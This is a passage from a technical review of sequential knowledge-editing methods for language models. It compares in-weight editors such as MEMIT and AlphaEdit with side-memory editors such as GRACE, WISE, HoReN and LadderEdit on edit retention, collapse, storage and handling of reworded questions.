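| Method | CounterFact, 20,877 edits | ZsRE, 19,086 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.2 / 9.4 / 89.8 | 36.1 / 35.1 / 32.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 / 51.0 / 49.1 | 1.0 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 22.3 / 20.3 / 1.6 |
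| UltraEdit | 60.1 / 52.9 / 43.9 | 77.6 / 75.2 / 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 | 93.2 / 88.3 / 32.2 |

With anchoring, an editor that had collapsed kept nearly all its edits, but CounterFact locality fell from 89.8 to 60.4. Guessing would score 50, so the edited model had lost about three quarters of its margin over chance on questions about neighbouring subjects. ZsRE locality didn't fall, but its unrelated questions rarely detect this kind of damage. In a separate run of 10,000 CounterFact edits, GRACE scored 88.4 on locality and AlphaEdit with anchoring scored 64.6.

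The anchored model also kept most of its scores on general language tests to the end of the CounterFact run, but its ability to recognize paraphrases declined noticeably. The other in-weight editors in that run fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

Anchoring's rescaling could have weakened each edit, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues also tested 1,000 edits, each made separately to the original model. MEMIT's reliability was 98.2% with or without anchoring, but its generalization fell from 90.8% to 88.0% among the quarter of edits that anchoring shrank most.

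The size of the values seems to matter more than the number of edits. When the researchers applied the edits with the largest updates first, AlphaEdit's overall CounterFact score after 1,500 edits was 54.7, compared with 81.8 in the usual order. With anchoring, the score was 87.7 with the largest updates first and 86.3 in the usual order.

Norm feedback is only part of the explanation. On Llama-3, anchoring delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to about 1,500, while AlphaEdit with anchoring never collapsed. One likely reason is that sequential MEMIT does not account for the keys it has already edited, whereas AlphaEdit does.

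### Trimming the updates

Several groups have tried to limit the damage by restricting the update. Two of their methods use singular values. Any matrix is a sum of separate mappings, each taking one input direction to one output direction, and each mapping's singular value is its strength.

PRUNE, which Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update to keep the condition number low. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and when it is high, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionate change in the output. PRUNE didn't help much in the one-at-a-time runs on Llama-3, where it and plain MEMIT both collapsed at about 400 edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues applied PRUNE and three similar methods to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores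 earlier edits, and found that the methods postponed collapse by a few hundred edits at most.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) proposes ENCORE, a version of MEMIT that stops optimizing the new value as soon as the new object is the model's most probable answer, and that penalizes large changes to the weights. According to Liu, Zhu and colleagues, ENCORE still had a reliability of 92.0% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3. On WikiBigEdit it collapsed at about 25,000 edits, and by 32,541 it retained only 4.8% of them. With anchoring added, it retained 76.8%.

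In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigate which parts of the matrix the edits damage. They rebuilt Llama-3's MLP matrices from only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, and the model kept about 62.6% of its score on four language tests. A model that guessed would also keep much of its score, because three of the tests have only two possible answers. Their second experiment is more convincing. They added random changes of equal size to different parts of the matrix, and changes to the strongest mappings did by far the most harm.

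They then applied 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability held up for about 10 rounds and had almost vanished by round 20, when the strongest input directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The timing doesn't establish causation, because performance began to fall after round 10, but the overall similarity of the strongest part of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15.

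REVIVE removes from each update every component that reads from or writes to a protected direction. With REVIVE, sequential MEMIT on Llama-3 scored 83.5% for reliability after 10,000 ZsRE edits, again in rounds of 100, which is an easier schedule than one edit at a time. The REVIVE paper reports runs of up to 20,000 edits. REVIVE gets these results while using less of the matrix than MEMIT does.

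### Computing the batch solution one edit at a time

Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, long after sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed on the same model. This comparison is the clearest test of the two explanations. Liu, Liu and colleagues later showed that an editor can reach the batch solution without seeing the edits in advance.

MEMIT's batch solution after *j* edits depends on two running totals. With *r*ᵢ as the gap for edit *i*, measured on the original weights *W*₀, and *C*₀ as the term that protects the pretrained associations, the total change to the matrix is

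$$\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_ik_i^T, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^T$$

A new edit adds one term to each total. Some algebra then gives the new solution in terms of the previous one:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + (r_{j+1} - \Delta_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The formula accounts for earlier edits in two ways. The matrix *A* contains the keys of all earlier edits, so its inverse reduces the update's effect on those keys. The subtracted term, Δⱼ*k*ⱼ₊₁, is the shift that earlier edits have already caused at the new key, so the editor adds only what is still missing.

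In the Space Needle example, the simple rule wrote the edit for Pike Place Market along that subject's key, (1, 0, 0), which damaged the Space Needle's value. If the protecting term is very small, the new rule writes the same edit along (1, 0, −1), which is at right angles to the Space Needle's key. This gives the joint solution from the first example, in which both edits hold.

Liu, Liu and colleagues sort sequential editors by how much of this history they use, and prove an upper limit on how far the norm of *W* can grow in each case. They use a matrix with a single entry to show that growth can reach these rates. In this example, the key and the protecting term are both 1, and every edit asks for a change of 1. The last two columns give the total change in the example.

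| Type of editor | History it uses | Growth limit after *t* edits | Total change, 1,000 edits | Total change, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MEMIT | None | Proportional to *t* | 500 | 5,000 |
| AlphaEdit, as usually run | Earlier keys | Proportional to 1 + log *t* | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | Earlier keys and earlier shifts | Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first two rows overshoot because the example measures every gap on the original weights, so the editor repeats changes it has already made. An editor that measured the gap on the current weights, as ROME's formula does, would in effect subtract the earlier shifts. If it also included the earlier keys in *A* and used the same target values, its update would be identical to the batch-equivalent one.

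In practice the targets differ because the usual editors compute each one on the already edited model, which introduces norm feedback. The two explanations therefore overlap more than their separate derivations suggest. The growth limits also assume that the gaps never exceed a fixed length, but Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that close to collapse the gaps grow along with the weights, and growth can then be much faster.

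They tested the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with one edit per step, and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the most probable answer. The other scores are percentage accuracies on tests of general ability.

| Score (%) | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 | ZsRE, 1,000 | ZsRE, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
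| Generalization | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 83.5 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

General ability barely changed. Locality scores were low, but they seem to be low even for an unedited model. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, SERAC installed none of its 10,000 CounterFact edits and scored 21.6%, which is probably close to the unedited model's score. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the same test, so by this measure it did little damage. On Qwen3-8B, locality fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, and there is no unedited score to compare it with.

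The norms of the edited matrices stayed fairly stable between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, rising by 25% in the first edited layer and by 4% to 12% in the other four.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit with side-memory editors after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
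| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The in-weight editor kept slightly fewer edits than the side memories but handled rewordings far better. The WISE result is hard to trust on its own, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured only 17.9% reliability for WISE after the same number of CounterFact edits to a Llama-3 model, even though they used an easier definition of success.

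The fastest way of applying the formula updates the inverse of *A* and the weights step by step, and in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors accumulate. This method kept 81.2% of the 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B, compared with 91.3% for batch editing. Keeping the two totals and recomputing the change from the original weights at every step matched the batch result exactly. The totals stay the same size however many edits they summarize, and the model doesn't use them when it answers a question.

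The equivalence is exact only if the edited layers are independent of one another, and in MEMIT's procedure they are not. On Qwen3-8B, an editor that accounted for this dependence by recomputing the target values on the edited model kept 93.8% of 10,000 CounterFact edits and 98.3% of 10,000 ZsRE edits, compared with 92.1% and 91.3% for standard multi-layer batch editing. These matrices can therefore hold more edits than the batch solution stores in them.

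### How much room the repairs reveal

A joint solution fitted 10,000 edits into the same matrices where sequential editors failed at 2,000, so the sequential editors had not run out of capacity. This inference is sound for that model, those layers and those edits, and 10,000 is only a lower bound on how many edits would fit.

The lower bound is already higher than the strictest version of the saturation argument allows. The output matrix in each Llama-3-8B layer has 14,336 columns, so it can return independently chosen exact values for at most 14,336 keys. AlphaEdit with anchoring kept 98.0% of 20,877 CounterFact edits. It spreads its edits over several layers, and the test checks only whether the model prefers the new object to the old one. Still, keeping more than 14,336 edits is what one would expect if an answer only has to rank first. On WikiBigEdit, which requires the model to produce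 the right answer, the same editor kept 80.5% of 32,541 edits, although the model may have known some of those facts already.

Two results could still be early signs of crowding. The first is the slow fall in the batch-equivalent editor's reliability on CounterFact, from 98.8% to 91.3%, even though its formula gives the best available trade-off under MEMIT's objective. Part of that decline may come from the objective itself, which gives the pretrained associations a fixed and heavy weight. The second is the loss of neighbouring facts under anchoring. Nobody has shown whether a better update would have preserved them. If no update could, the matrices were already too full to take the edits without losing pretrained knowledge.

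*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap between what weights can store and what optimization gets them to store, in a setting outside fact editing. It uses models whose weights are rounded to 4 bits, so each stored number stands for a small interval. The method trains new knowledge into the model by moving weights only within those intervals, so rounding the result returns the released file exactly. As the number of facts presented rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the amount the model absorbed grew about sixfold, while the weights used roughly 1% of the available space. The paper calls this range "optimization-limited, not capacity-limited".

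The 1% figure measures how far the weights moved, which is weak evidence about how many facts would fit. Comparing training schedules gives more direct evidence. The model recalled 61.2% of 3,000 facts when trained on them all at once. When trained on the same facts in sequence, it recalled only about a fifth as many, and replaying some earlier material with each new group raised this to about half.

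Each update still used up a constant fraction of the remaining space, and Liu, Lu and colleagues estimate that the weights could absorb only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much over a whole sequence of updates as in the first one. Rounding the weights again to make a new release restored the space but lowered average accuracy on general tests by about 0.8 points each time.

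## Do side memories fill up as well?

A codebook doesn't fill up, because it adds a row whenever a new edit needs one, but its storage grows. After several thousand edits, it is larger than the matrix it protects. A side matrix has a fixed size and loses edits as they accumulate. These losses begin well before the matrix reaches its theoretical limits, so they probably come more from how the editor trains and routes the edits than from a lack of room.

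### What a codebook row costs

The size of a row depends on where the codebook sits. On a whole MLP of LLaMA-2-7B, the key and the value each have 4,096 entries, so a row takes 8,192 numbers. The output matrix inside that MLP has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, and the codebook reaches the same size at

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 11{,}008}{2 \times 4{,}096} = 5{,}504 \text{ rows}$$

A codebook on the output matrix itself has longer keys and gets there at about 3,000 rows.

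A matrix could in principle store the same associations in less space than a codebook. By the rank bound, this output matrix can return exact chosen values for up to 11,008 keys, or one for every 4,096 weights. That is half the size of the shorter codebook row, because the matrix doesn't store the keys. If the right answer only has to rank first, the limit is about 28 weights per association. The codebook's extra numbers keep later edits from disturbing the stored values.

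HoReN's run of 50,000 edits used LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose output matrices have 14,336 columns. Fang and colleagues give HoReN's keys and values the same length, *d*. If *d* is 4,096, the codebook reaches the size of one output matrix at 7,168 edits, and 50,000 rows take 410 million numbers, or about seven matrices. But they also describe the stored vectors as coming from inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity, where this model's vectors have 14,336 entries. With keys of that length and values of 4,096, the total would be 922 million, or nearly 16 matrices. Both totals are upper limits, because an edit that matches an existing row with the same answer retrains that row instead of adding one.

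Even the larger total is only about 11% of the model's weights, so the growth is manageable. But because of that growth, HoReN's retention at 50,000 edits can't be compared directly with that of an editor that works within a few matrices of fixed size.

### How many edits fit into WISE's side matrix

Wang and colleagues call the average number of edits stored per weight "knowledge density". WISE's random masks are meant to keep this density from being too low or too high. In experiments, the researchers varied the number of shards and the share of the matrix each shard may change.

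With two shards, a mask of 20% worked best. With more shards, the best mask was larger. In the best settings, about 3% of the weights belonged to every shard, which implies masks of about 31% for three shards and 50% for five. Other mask sizes can work about as well. In another run of 1,000 edits, two shards with 30% masks scored .79 on reliability and .73 on generalization, compared with .77 and .72 at the default 20%.

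From these experiments, Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% of the matrix can hold at least 500 edits. At 500 edits, that is about 18,000 weights per edit, more than a codebook row of either size. "Hold" is generous, though, because about a quarter of the edits failed after the two shards were merged.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the number of weights per edit was not the main limit. They gave each of five shards a non-overlapping 20% of the matrix and made 1,000 edits. Each shard had 200 edits and about 45,000 weights per edit, 2.5 times as many as in the default setting. Reliability was .64 and generalization .61, compared with .73 and .68 for random masks of the same size, which overlap. They conclude that shared weights act as "anchors" that help the shards merge.

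Separate weights also don't prevent interference. If *D*₁ to *D*₅ are the changes made by the five shards, the merged matrix shifts the value of any key *k* by

$$(W' - W)\,k = D_1k + D_2k + D_3k + D_4k + D_5k$$

so a question about an edit in the first shard also picks up the changes made by the other four. In the Space Needle example, one shard might change only the top row of the matrix and another only the bottom row. No weight belongs to both, but the Space Needle's value has one entry from each row, so an edit to Pike Place Market in the bottom row still alters it.

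### Crowded matrices and wrong turnings

WISE-Retrieve, the version that starts a new side matrix when the current one is full, can lose an edit because the edits in a matrix damage one another or because the router sends a query to the wrong matrix. Wang and colleagues separated these two causes by also running it with an oracle that always picks the right matrix. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B.

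| Method | 2,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | .96 / .03 / 1.00 | .96 / .03 / 1.00 |
| MEMIT-MASS (one batch) | .64 / .58 / .55 | .58 / .53 / .47 |
| WISE-Retrieve with the oracle | .77 / .72 / 1.00 | .75 / .70 / 1.00 |

Even with the oracle, a quarter of 3,000 edits fail. The failure rate hardly depends on the total number of edits, since reliability was .77 at 2,000 and a single WISE matrix also scored .77 at 1,000. This is expected if each matrix receives its share of edits before the next takes over, so that none becomes more crowded than the others.

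The routing loss is the gap between the scores with the oracle and with the ordinary router. At 3,000 edits, reliability and generalization average about .73 with the oracle and .60 without it. The router picks the right matrix for only about 60% of queries. If those queries succeed as often as they do with the oracle, the misrouted ones must succeed about 40% of the time. This is close to the .36 that the unedited model scores on ZsRE, so a misrouted query probably gets roughly the answer it would have had before editing.

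WISE-Merge puts all edits into one matrix, so it doesn't have to choose between matrices. Its reliability and generalization average about .57 at 3,000 edits, so packing the edits together lowers scores about as much as misrouting them, although the repeated merging may cause some of that loss.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce misrouting. While training a new matrix, they replayed some edits from earlier matrices and penalized the new one for responding to them. Routing accuracy rose to nearly 88% at 3,000 edits, and the average of reliability and generalization improved by 8.4%. This method requires storing the old edits, but they are short texts that take little space.

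The router also affects what the matrix retains. When Wang and colleagues left out the margin loss, which keeps the matrix's response to unrelated questions small, reliability after 1,000 edits rose from .77 to .84 and generalization from .72 to .79, but locality fell to .72. After a single edit, reliability rose by only .02 and generalization by .04. The margin loss may limit how the edits can use the matrix, or the looser router may send more edited questions to the matrix.

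None of this is clear evidence of saturation. One matrix already loses about a quarter of its edits at 1,000. WISE trains every token of an answer, and each token has its own key. With answers of three or four tokens, 3,000 edits would need roughly 10,000 keys, which is close to the rank bound set by the matrix's 11,008 columns. But 1,000 edits would need only a third of that, and the bound applies to exact values, which the model doesn't need. A better explanation for the losses is that WISE trains on one edit at a time, so each update can disturb earlier ones.

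### LadderEdit's compressed adapters

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LadderEdit*, start from the opposite extreme, a separate low-rank adapter for every edit. Their adapters have rank 8 and about 5 million weights each, spread over several of the model's matrices. On LLaMA-3-8B, 10,000 of them take 100.93 GB, while the model itself takes about 16 GB at the same precision. LadderEdit compresses each adapter after training it, in four steps:

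1. It trains the full rank-8 adapter for the new edit.
2. It splits the adapter's change to each matrix into components ordered by strength, and predicts how many it needs to keep. The prediction weighs the part of the change that would be lost against how comfortably the full adapter passes its tests.
3. It tests the truncated adapter on the edited question, on rewordings and on unrelated questions.
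4. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit adds one rank and tests it again, up to the full rank of 8.

This takes 1.21 tests per edit on average, compared with 8 for trying every rank. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, 79.4% of the adapters had rank 1, 16.1% had rank 2, and only 0.1% needed the full rank.

The memory formula simplifies this by assuming that every hard edit goes straight to the full adapter:

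$$M = N P_r + K\,(P_E - P_r)$$

Here *N* is the number of edits, *K* the number of hard ones, *P*ᵣ the size of an adapter truncated to rank *r*, and *P*ₑ the size of a full one. A full adapter takes about 10.1 MB and a rank-1 adapter 1.26 MB, so for 10,000 edits the first term is 12.6 GB, and each hard edit adds 8.8 MB. The measured total was 19.44 GB, which would correspond to about 770 hard edits. Compression thus reduced storage by a factor of 5.2. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, LadderEdit scored the same as the full adapters on all three measures.

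Yu and colleagues acknowledge that storage still grows in proportion to the number of edits. They report a storage saving of about a factor of 12 at 50,000 edits, but this conflicts with their formula. If every edit keeps at least a rank-1 version of a rank-8 adapter, the saving can't exceed a factor of 8.

The longest test applied 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B. MEMOIR, one of the competing editors, has a store that stays the same size however many edits it receives.

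| Method | 10,000 edits | 50,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| LadderEdit | .77 / .87 / .99 | .75 / .84 / .98 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / .31 / 1.00 | .99 / .28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | .59 / .57 / 1.00 | .43 / .41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | .72 / .75 / .83 | .66 / .68 / .73 |
| AlphaEdit | .72 / .77 / .74 | .62 / .60 / .71 |

LadderEdit has the best balance, but it received the correct adapter for every question, while GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR had to find the edit with their own routers. In a separate test at 1,000 ZsRE edits, LadderEdit's average over the three measures fell from .95 to .92 when a trained retrieval model chose the adapter, and to .88 when an off-the-shelf one did. Retrieval is probably harder with 50 times as many edits to choose from.

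Some results are also odd. On the same model, AlphaEdit did better after 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits than after 2,000 ZsRE edits, where it scored .51, .46 and .18. On Mistral-7B, the reliability of the full adapters fell from 1.00 after 100 ZsRE edits to .81 after 2,000. The adapters are separate and the test supplies the right one, so later edits cannot damage earlier ones. Perhaps the longer runs included harder edits, or the implementation has a fault.

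LadderEdit uses by far the most storage per edit of these methods, averaging 1.9 MB at 10,000 edits. A codebook row of 8,192 numbers at the same precision takes about 16 KB. MEMOIR's entire store takes 0.14 GB on LLaMA-3-8B, less than a hundredth of the size of LadderEdit's. Yet LadderEdit is behind GRACE on reliability, so storage alone does not determine how many edits an editor keeps.

### What an equal-storage test would need

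A fair test of saturation would control four things:

- Storage: every editor gets the same budget, for example the 45 million numbers of one LLaMA-2-7B output matrix. An in-weight editor adds nothing to the model, so its fair counterpart is a side matrix of the same size. Any numbers an editor keeps between edits should be counted separately. Batch-equivalent editing, for instance, stores a matrix of past keys that on LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 × 14,336 entries per edited layer, 3.5 times as many as the output matrix it edits.
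- Edits: every editor receives the same facts in the same order. The mix of answers matters, because repeated answers let a codebook share rows but can reduce the number of associations a matrix can hold.
- Fitting: each store takes the edits both jointly and one at a time. If the joint fit keeps an edit that the sequential one loses, the store had room for it.
- Routing: each side memory runs once with its own router and once with a perfect one, so that a misrouted query doesn't count as a lost edit.

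The test should then be repeated with fewer columns. If the stores are saturated, halving the number of columns should roughly halve the number of edits a joint fit can hold. If the training procedure causes the losses, the number of columns should matter much less.

Four existing comparisons meet some of these conditions:

| Comparison | Same storage | Same edits | Fitting | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
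| GRACE and WISE-Merge, 3,000 edits | Nearly | Yes | Sequential only | No |
| WISE-Retrieve with and without the oracle, 3,000 edits | Yes | Yes | Sequential only | In one run |
| LadderEdit and other adapter stores, 512 edits | Yes | Yes | Each edit alone | Yes |
| Batch and sequential in-weight editing, up to 10,000 edits | Yes | Yes | Both | Not needed |

In the first comparison, GRACE seems to have run on the same output matrix that WISE copies. If so, its 3,000 rows happen to take almost exactly as much space as WISE's side matrix. GRACE kept far more edits when tested on the original wording, but WISE answered far more rewordings correctly.

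LadderEdit's comparison gave each method the same storage limit, about 18% of what 512 full adapters would need. Keeping 91 full adapters and dropping the other edits scored .43 on CounterFact and .42 on ZsRE, on a scale that combines the three measures. Storing every edit at rank 1 scored .75 and .77 with even less space, and LadderEdit scored .86 and .87. An editor can therefore score about twice as high with the same storage by dividing it well, so a low score at a given size doesn't show that a store is full. But each adapter holds a single edit, so this test can't show whether edits that share a store crowd one another out.

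Of the four, only in-weight editing has been tested with both kinds of fitting. The same comparison is missing for a side matrix with a perfect router and enough edits that the joint fit starts to fail.

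## What do side-memory editors lose when a question is reworded?

GRACE recalls nearly every edit on its original wording, but it loses almost all of them when someone rewords the question. Other side-memory editors lose much less, so the weakness seems to come from how GRACE matches questions to edits, not from keeping the edits outside the weights.

Fang and colleagues measured the difference after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B:

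| Method | Where it keeps the edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Original weights | .97 | .92 | .74 |
| UltraEdit | Original weights | .88 | .86 | .54 |
| GRACE | Codebook | .99 | .05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | Side matrix | .62 | .59 | .99 |
| HoReN | Codebook | .99 | .93 | .99 |

WISE had already lost more than a third of its edits, but rewording lowered its score by only another .03. GRACE's generalization score was already .06 after 100 edits, so a crowded codebook doesn't explain its low score.

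### Why a codebook misses a rewording

GRACE uses the vector at the prompt's last token as its query. In an autoregressive model, that vector depends on the whole prompt. "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and "On which continent is Berkner Island located?" both end in a question mark, but the words before it differ, so the vectors do too. The original wording always reproduces the stored key, but a rewording matches only if its vector falls within the key's radius.

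Wang and colleagues made 15 ZsRE edits in a row to LLaMA-2-7B with GRACE, trying starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500. For each rewording and each unrelated question, they recorded the distance to the nearest key and that key's radius. Generalization was low and locality high at every starting radius.

A large starting radius doesn't help, because a split cuts it to half the distance between the two conflicting keys. Questions about different subjects often share most of their words, especially at the end, so their last-token vectors can be closer together than those of two wordings of the same question.

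Wang and colleagues conclude that the last token of an autoregressive model poorly represents what a sentence means. They point out that GRACE generalizes better on T5, whose encoder processes the whole question at once. PENME, another editor that matches by distance, may have a related difficulty. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) reports that, compared with the training set, rewordings in the test set lay slightly farther from the edit and unrelated prompts lay slightly closer.

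If a reworded question matches no entry in GRACE's codebook, it should score the same as it would on the unedited model. But on LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE's generalization score had fallen well below the unedited model's by 1,000 edits, so some rewordings may have matched the entry for a different edit.

### Why a subject-token key carries over

AlphaEdit, like ROME and MEMIT, writes each edit at the key for the subject's last token. Most rewordings keep the subject's name, and words after the name can't affect the vector at that token. In the Berkner Island example, the wordings differ before that point only in "Which continent is" versus "On which continent is". The editor also doesn't need to locate the subject in a new question, because the edited matrix processes every token.

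The edited matrix also responds in proportion to the overlap between keys, whereas a codebook row returns its whole value or nothing. If the key in a reworded question has an overlap coefficient of 0.9 with the edited key, the matrix returns 90% of the requested change, which may be enough for the new object to rank first.

UltraEdit scored .86 without identifying a subject, so using the subject token is not the only way to get this result. Fang and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit on layers 4 to 8 but put GRACE's codebook in layer 29, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of AlphaEdit's advantage comes from the choice of token.

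A subject-token key can also match too many questions, since every question about the subject passes through it. This may be one reason AlphaEdit changed most of the answers to related questions on WikiBigEdit.

### The wrong token or the wrong distance?

While Wang and colleagues blame the token that GRACE reads, Fang and colleagues mainly blame the way it measures distance. They argue that the direction of a key identifies the fact, while its length varies with things like the form and length of the prompt. Euclidean distance mixes the two. Suppose an edit's key is (3, 4):

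| Query | Vector | Euclidean distance to the key | Cosine similarity to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | (6, 8) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated question | (4, 0) | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The rewording's vector points in the same direction as the key but is twice as long, so the unrelated question is nearer to the key by Euclidean distance. Any radius that covers the rewording also covers the unrelated question. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it separates them easily.

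### HoReN's remedy

HoReN changes both the token and the distance, and adds a step borrowed from Hopfield networks. These are associative memories in which each stored pattern attracts nearby inputs, so that a distorted version of a pattern moves towards the original. For each question, HoReN does the following:

1. It averages the vectors *k* at the last 60% of the prompt's tokens.
2. It scales the average to length 1, which gives the query *q*. The stored keys also have length 1.
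3. It moves *q* a little towards the stored keys it most resembles.
4. It finds the key with the highest cosine similarity to *q* and accepts the match if the similarity is above a threshold, which is 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

If a key matches, HoReN adds that row's value to the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Step 3 uses the formulas

$$p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, qK^T), \qquad q_{new} = \frac{pK}{\|pK\|}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{(1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\, q_{new}}{\|(1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\, q_{new}\|}$$

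Each row of *K* is a stored key. The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights *p* that sum to 1, and *β* = 20 sets how much of the weight goes to the most similar keys. The vector *q*_new is the weighted average of the keys, scaled to length 1. The damping factor *γ* = 0.1 keeps the new query close to the old one.

When HoReN stores a new edit, it saves the query from step 2, before the move. Otherwise new keys would drift towards older ones and gradually bunch together. If a new edit matches an existing row but has a different answer, HoReN adds a second row and leaves the first unchanged. It doesn't shrink any radius, so a conflict can't push old rewordings out of range as it does in GRACE, although the new key may be closer to some of them.

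### What each part contributes

Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Every row of the table, including GRACE's, uses the average over the last 60% of tokens.

| Matching rule | Generalization, 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE's Euclidean distance | .06 | .06 | .07 | 1.00 |
| Unit-length keys | .41 | .37 | .33 | 1.00 |
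| Hopfield step without unit-length keys | .92 | .79 | .75 | .07 |
| Both (HoReN) | .88 | .92 | .93 | .99 |

Reading more tokens raised GRACE's score only from .05 to .07. It mattered much more when combined with unit-length keys and the Hopfield step. With those changes, averaging over 30% of the prompt or less gave a generalization of only .47 to .67 after 1,000 edits. Averaging over 80% or more lowered locality to between .74 and .84, because unrelated questions often begin in similar ways. Both diagnoses are therefore partly right, and fixing only one of the two problems gains little.

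Part of the unit-length result's gain from .07 to .33 could come from a wider region, because a Euclidean radius and a cosine threshold cover regions of different sizes.

The Hopfield step accounts for the largest gain, from .33 to .93, but with *γ* = 0.1 it can turn a query by at most about 6 degrees. The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, so a rewording can match only if it already lies within about 38 degrees of a key, a cosine similarity of about 0.79. Most of the rewordings that matched only after this step must have been just outside the threshold, and plain cosine matching with a threshold of 0.79 would have accepted them too. Because the ablation kept the threshold fixed, it doesn't show whether the Hopfield step protects unrelated answers better than a lower threshold would.

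The step moves even an unrelated query, because the formula scales the weighted average back to length 1. Fang and colleagues argue that the step barely moves such a query because the weights are spread evenly over many keys, but the query's main protection is the small step and high threshold.

Repeating the step removes that protection. Fang and colleagues analyse the standard Hopfield update, which has no damping or rescaling, and define an energy for each query:

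$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}$$

Each update lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance the query moves. The energy can't fall forever, so the moves must shrink, and the proof shows that the query settles at one point. That point is always a weighted average of stored keys. When *β* is large, it lies close to a single key, so every question ends up near some edit, even a question unrelated to all the edits.

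The proof doesn't cover HoReN's own damped update, but a calculation gives a similar result. Suppose an unrelated query has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one key, and that key gets all the weight. One step raises the similarity to 0.58, which is harmless. The seventh step raises it past 0.85, and the model gives the edit's answer. In the experiments, locality was about .95 with two steps, .6 with four, and .07 with eight or more.

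### Longer prompts and longer answers

HoReN does worse on more complicated prompts. Its generalization on WikiBigEdit was already down to .77 after 500 edits and hardly changed after that, so the cause is probably the prompts rather than the number of edits. These prompts may mention several entities or include dates, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that one key from one layer is too simple to represent them. They suggest storing several keys per edit or choosing the tokens according to sentence structure.

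HoReN still generalized better than the editors it was compared with. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its generalization score was .79 after 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits, about twice WISE's score. REPAIR, an extension of WISE that retrains the parts of side memory that make the most errors, scored .54.

The UnKE benchmark has answers several sentences long. It also tests rewordings of each question and sub-questions about single details in the answer. Its developers built an in-weight editor that is also called UnKE. The scores below, taken after 10, 100 and 500 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence two texts share.

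| Question | UnKE editor | HoReN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .43 / .41 / .21 | .55 / .43 / .38 |
| Reworded | .44 / .39 / .20 | .45 / .37 / .34 |
| About one detail | .46 / .30 / .14 | .42 / .36 / .33 |

HoReN was clearly ahead of the other editor at 500 edits, but the two were close at 100. Rewording the question lowered HoReN's score only slightly at 500 edits, so the matching seems to work there. Recall is weaker, since a score of .38 on the original question means the model reproduced only part of the passage. HoReN's fall from .55 to .38 is also surprising, because the rows of its codebook don't interfere with each other. The larger sets may contain harder passages, or more questions may have matched the wrong row.

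### Storage or matching?

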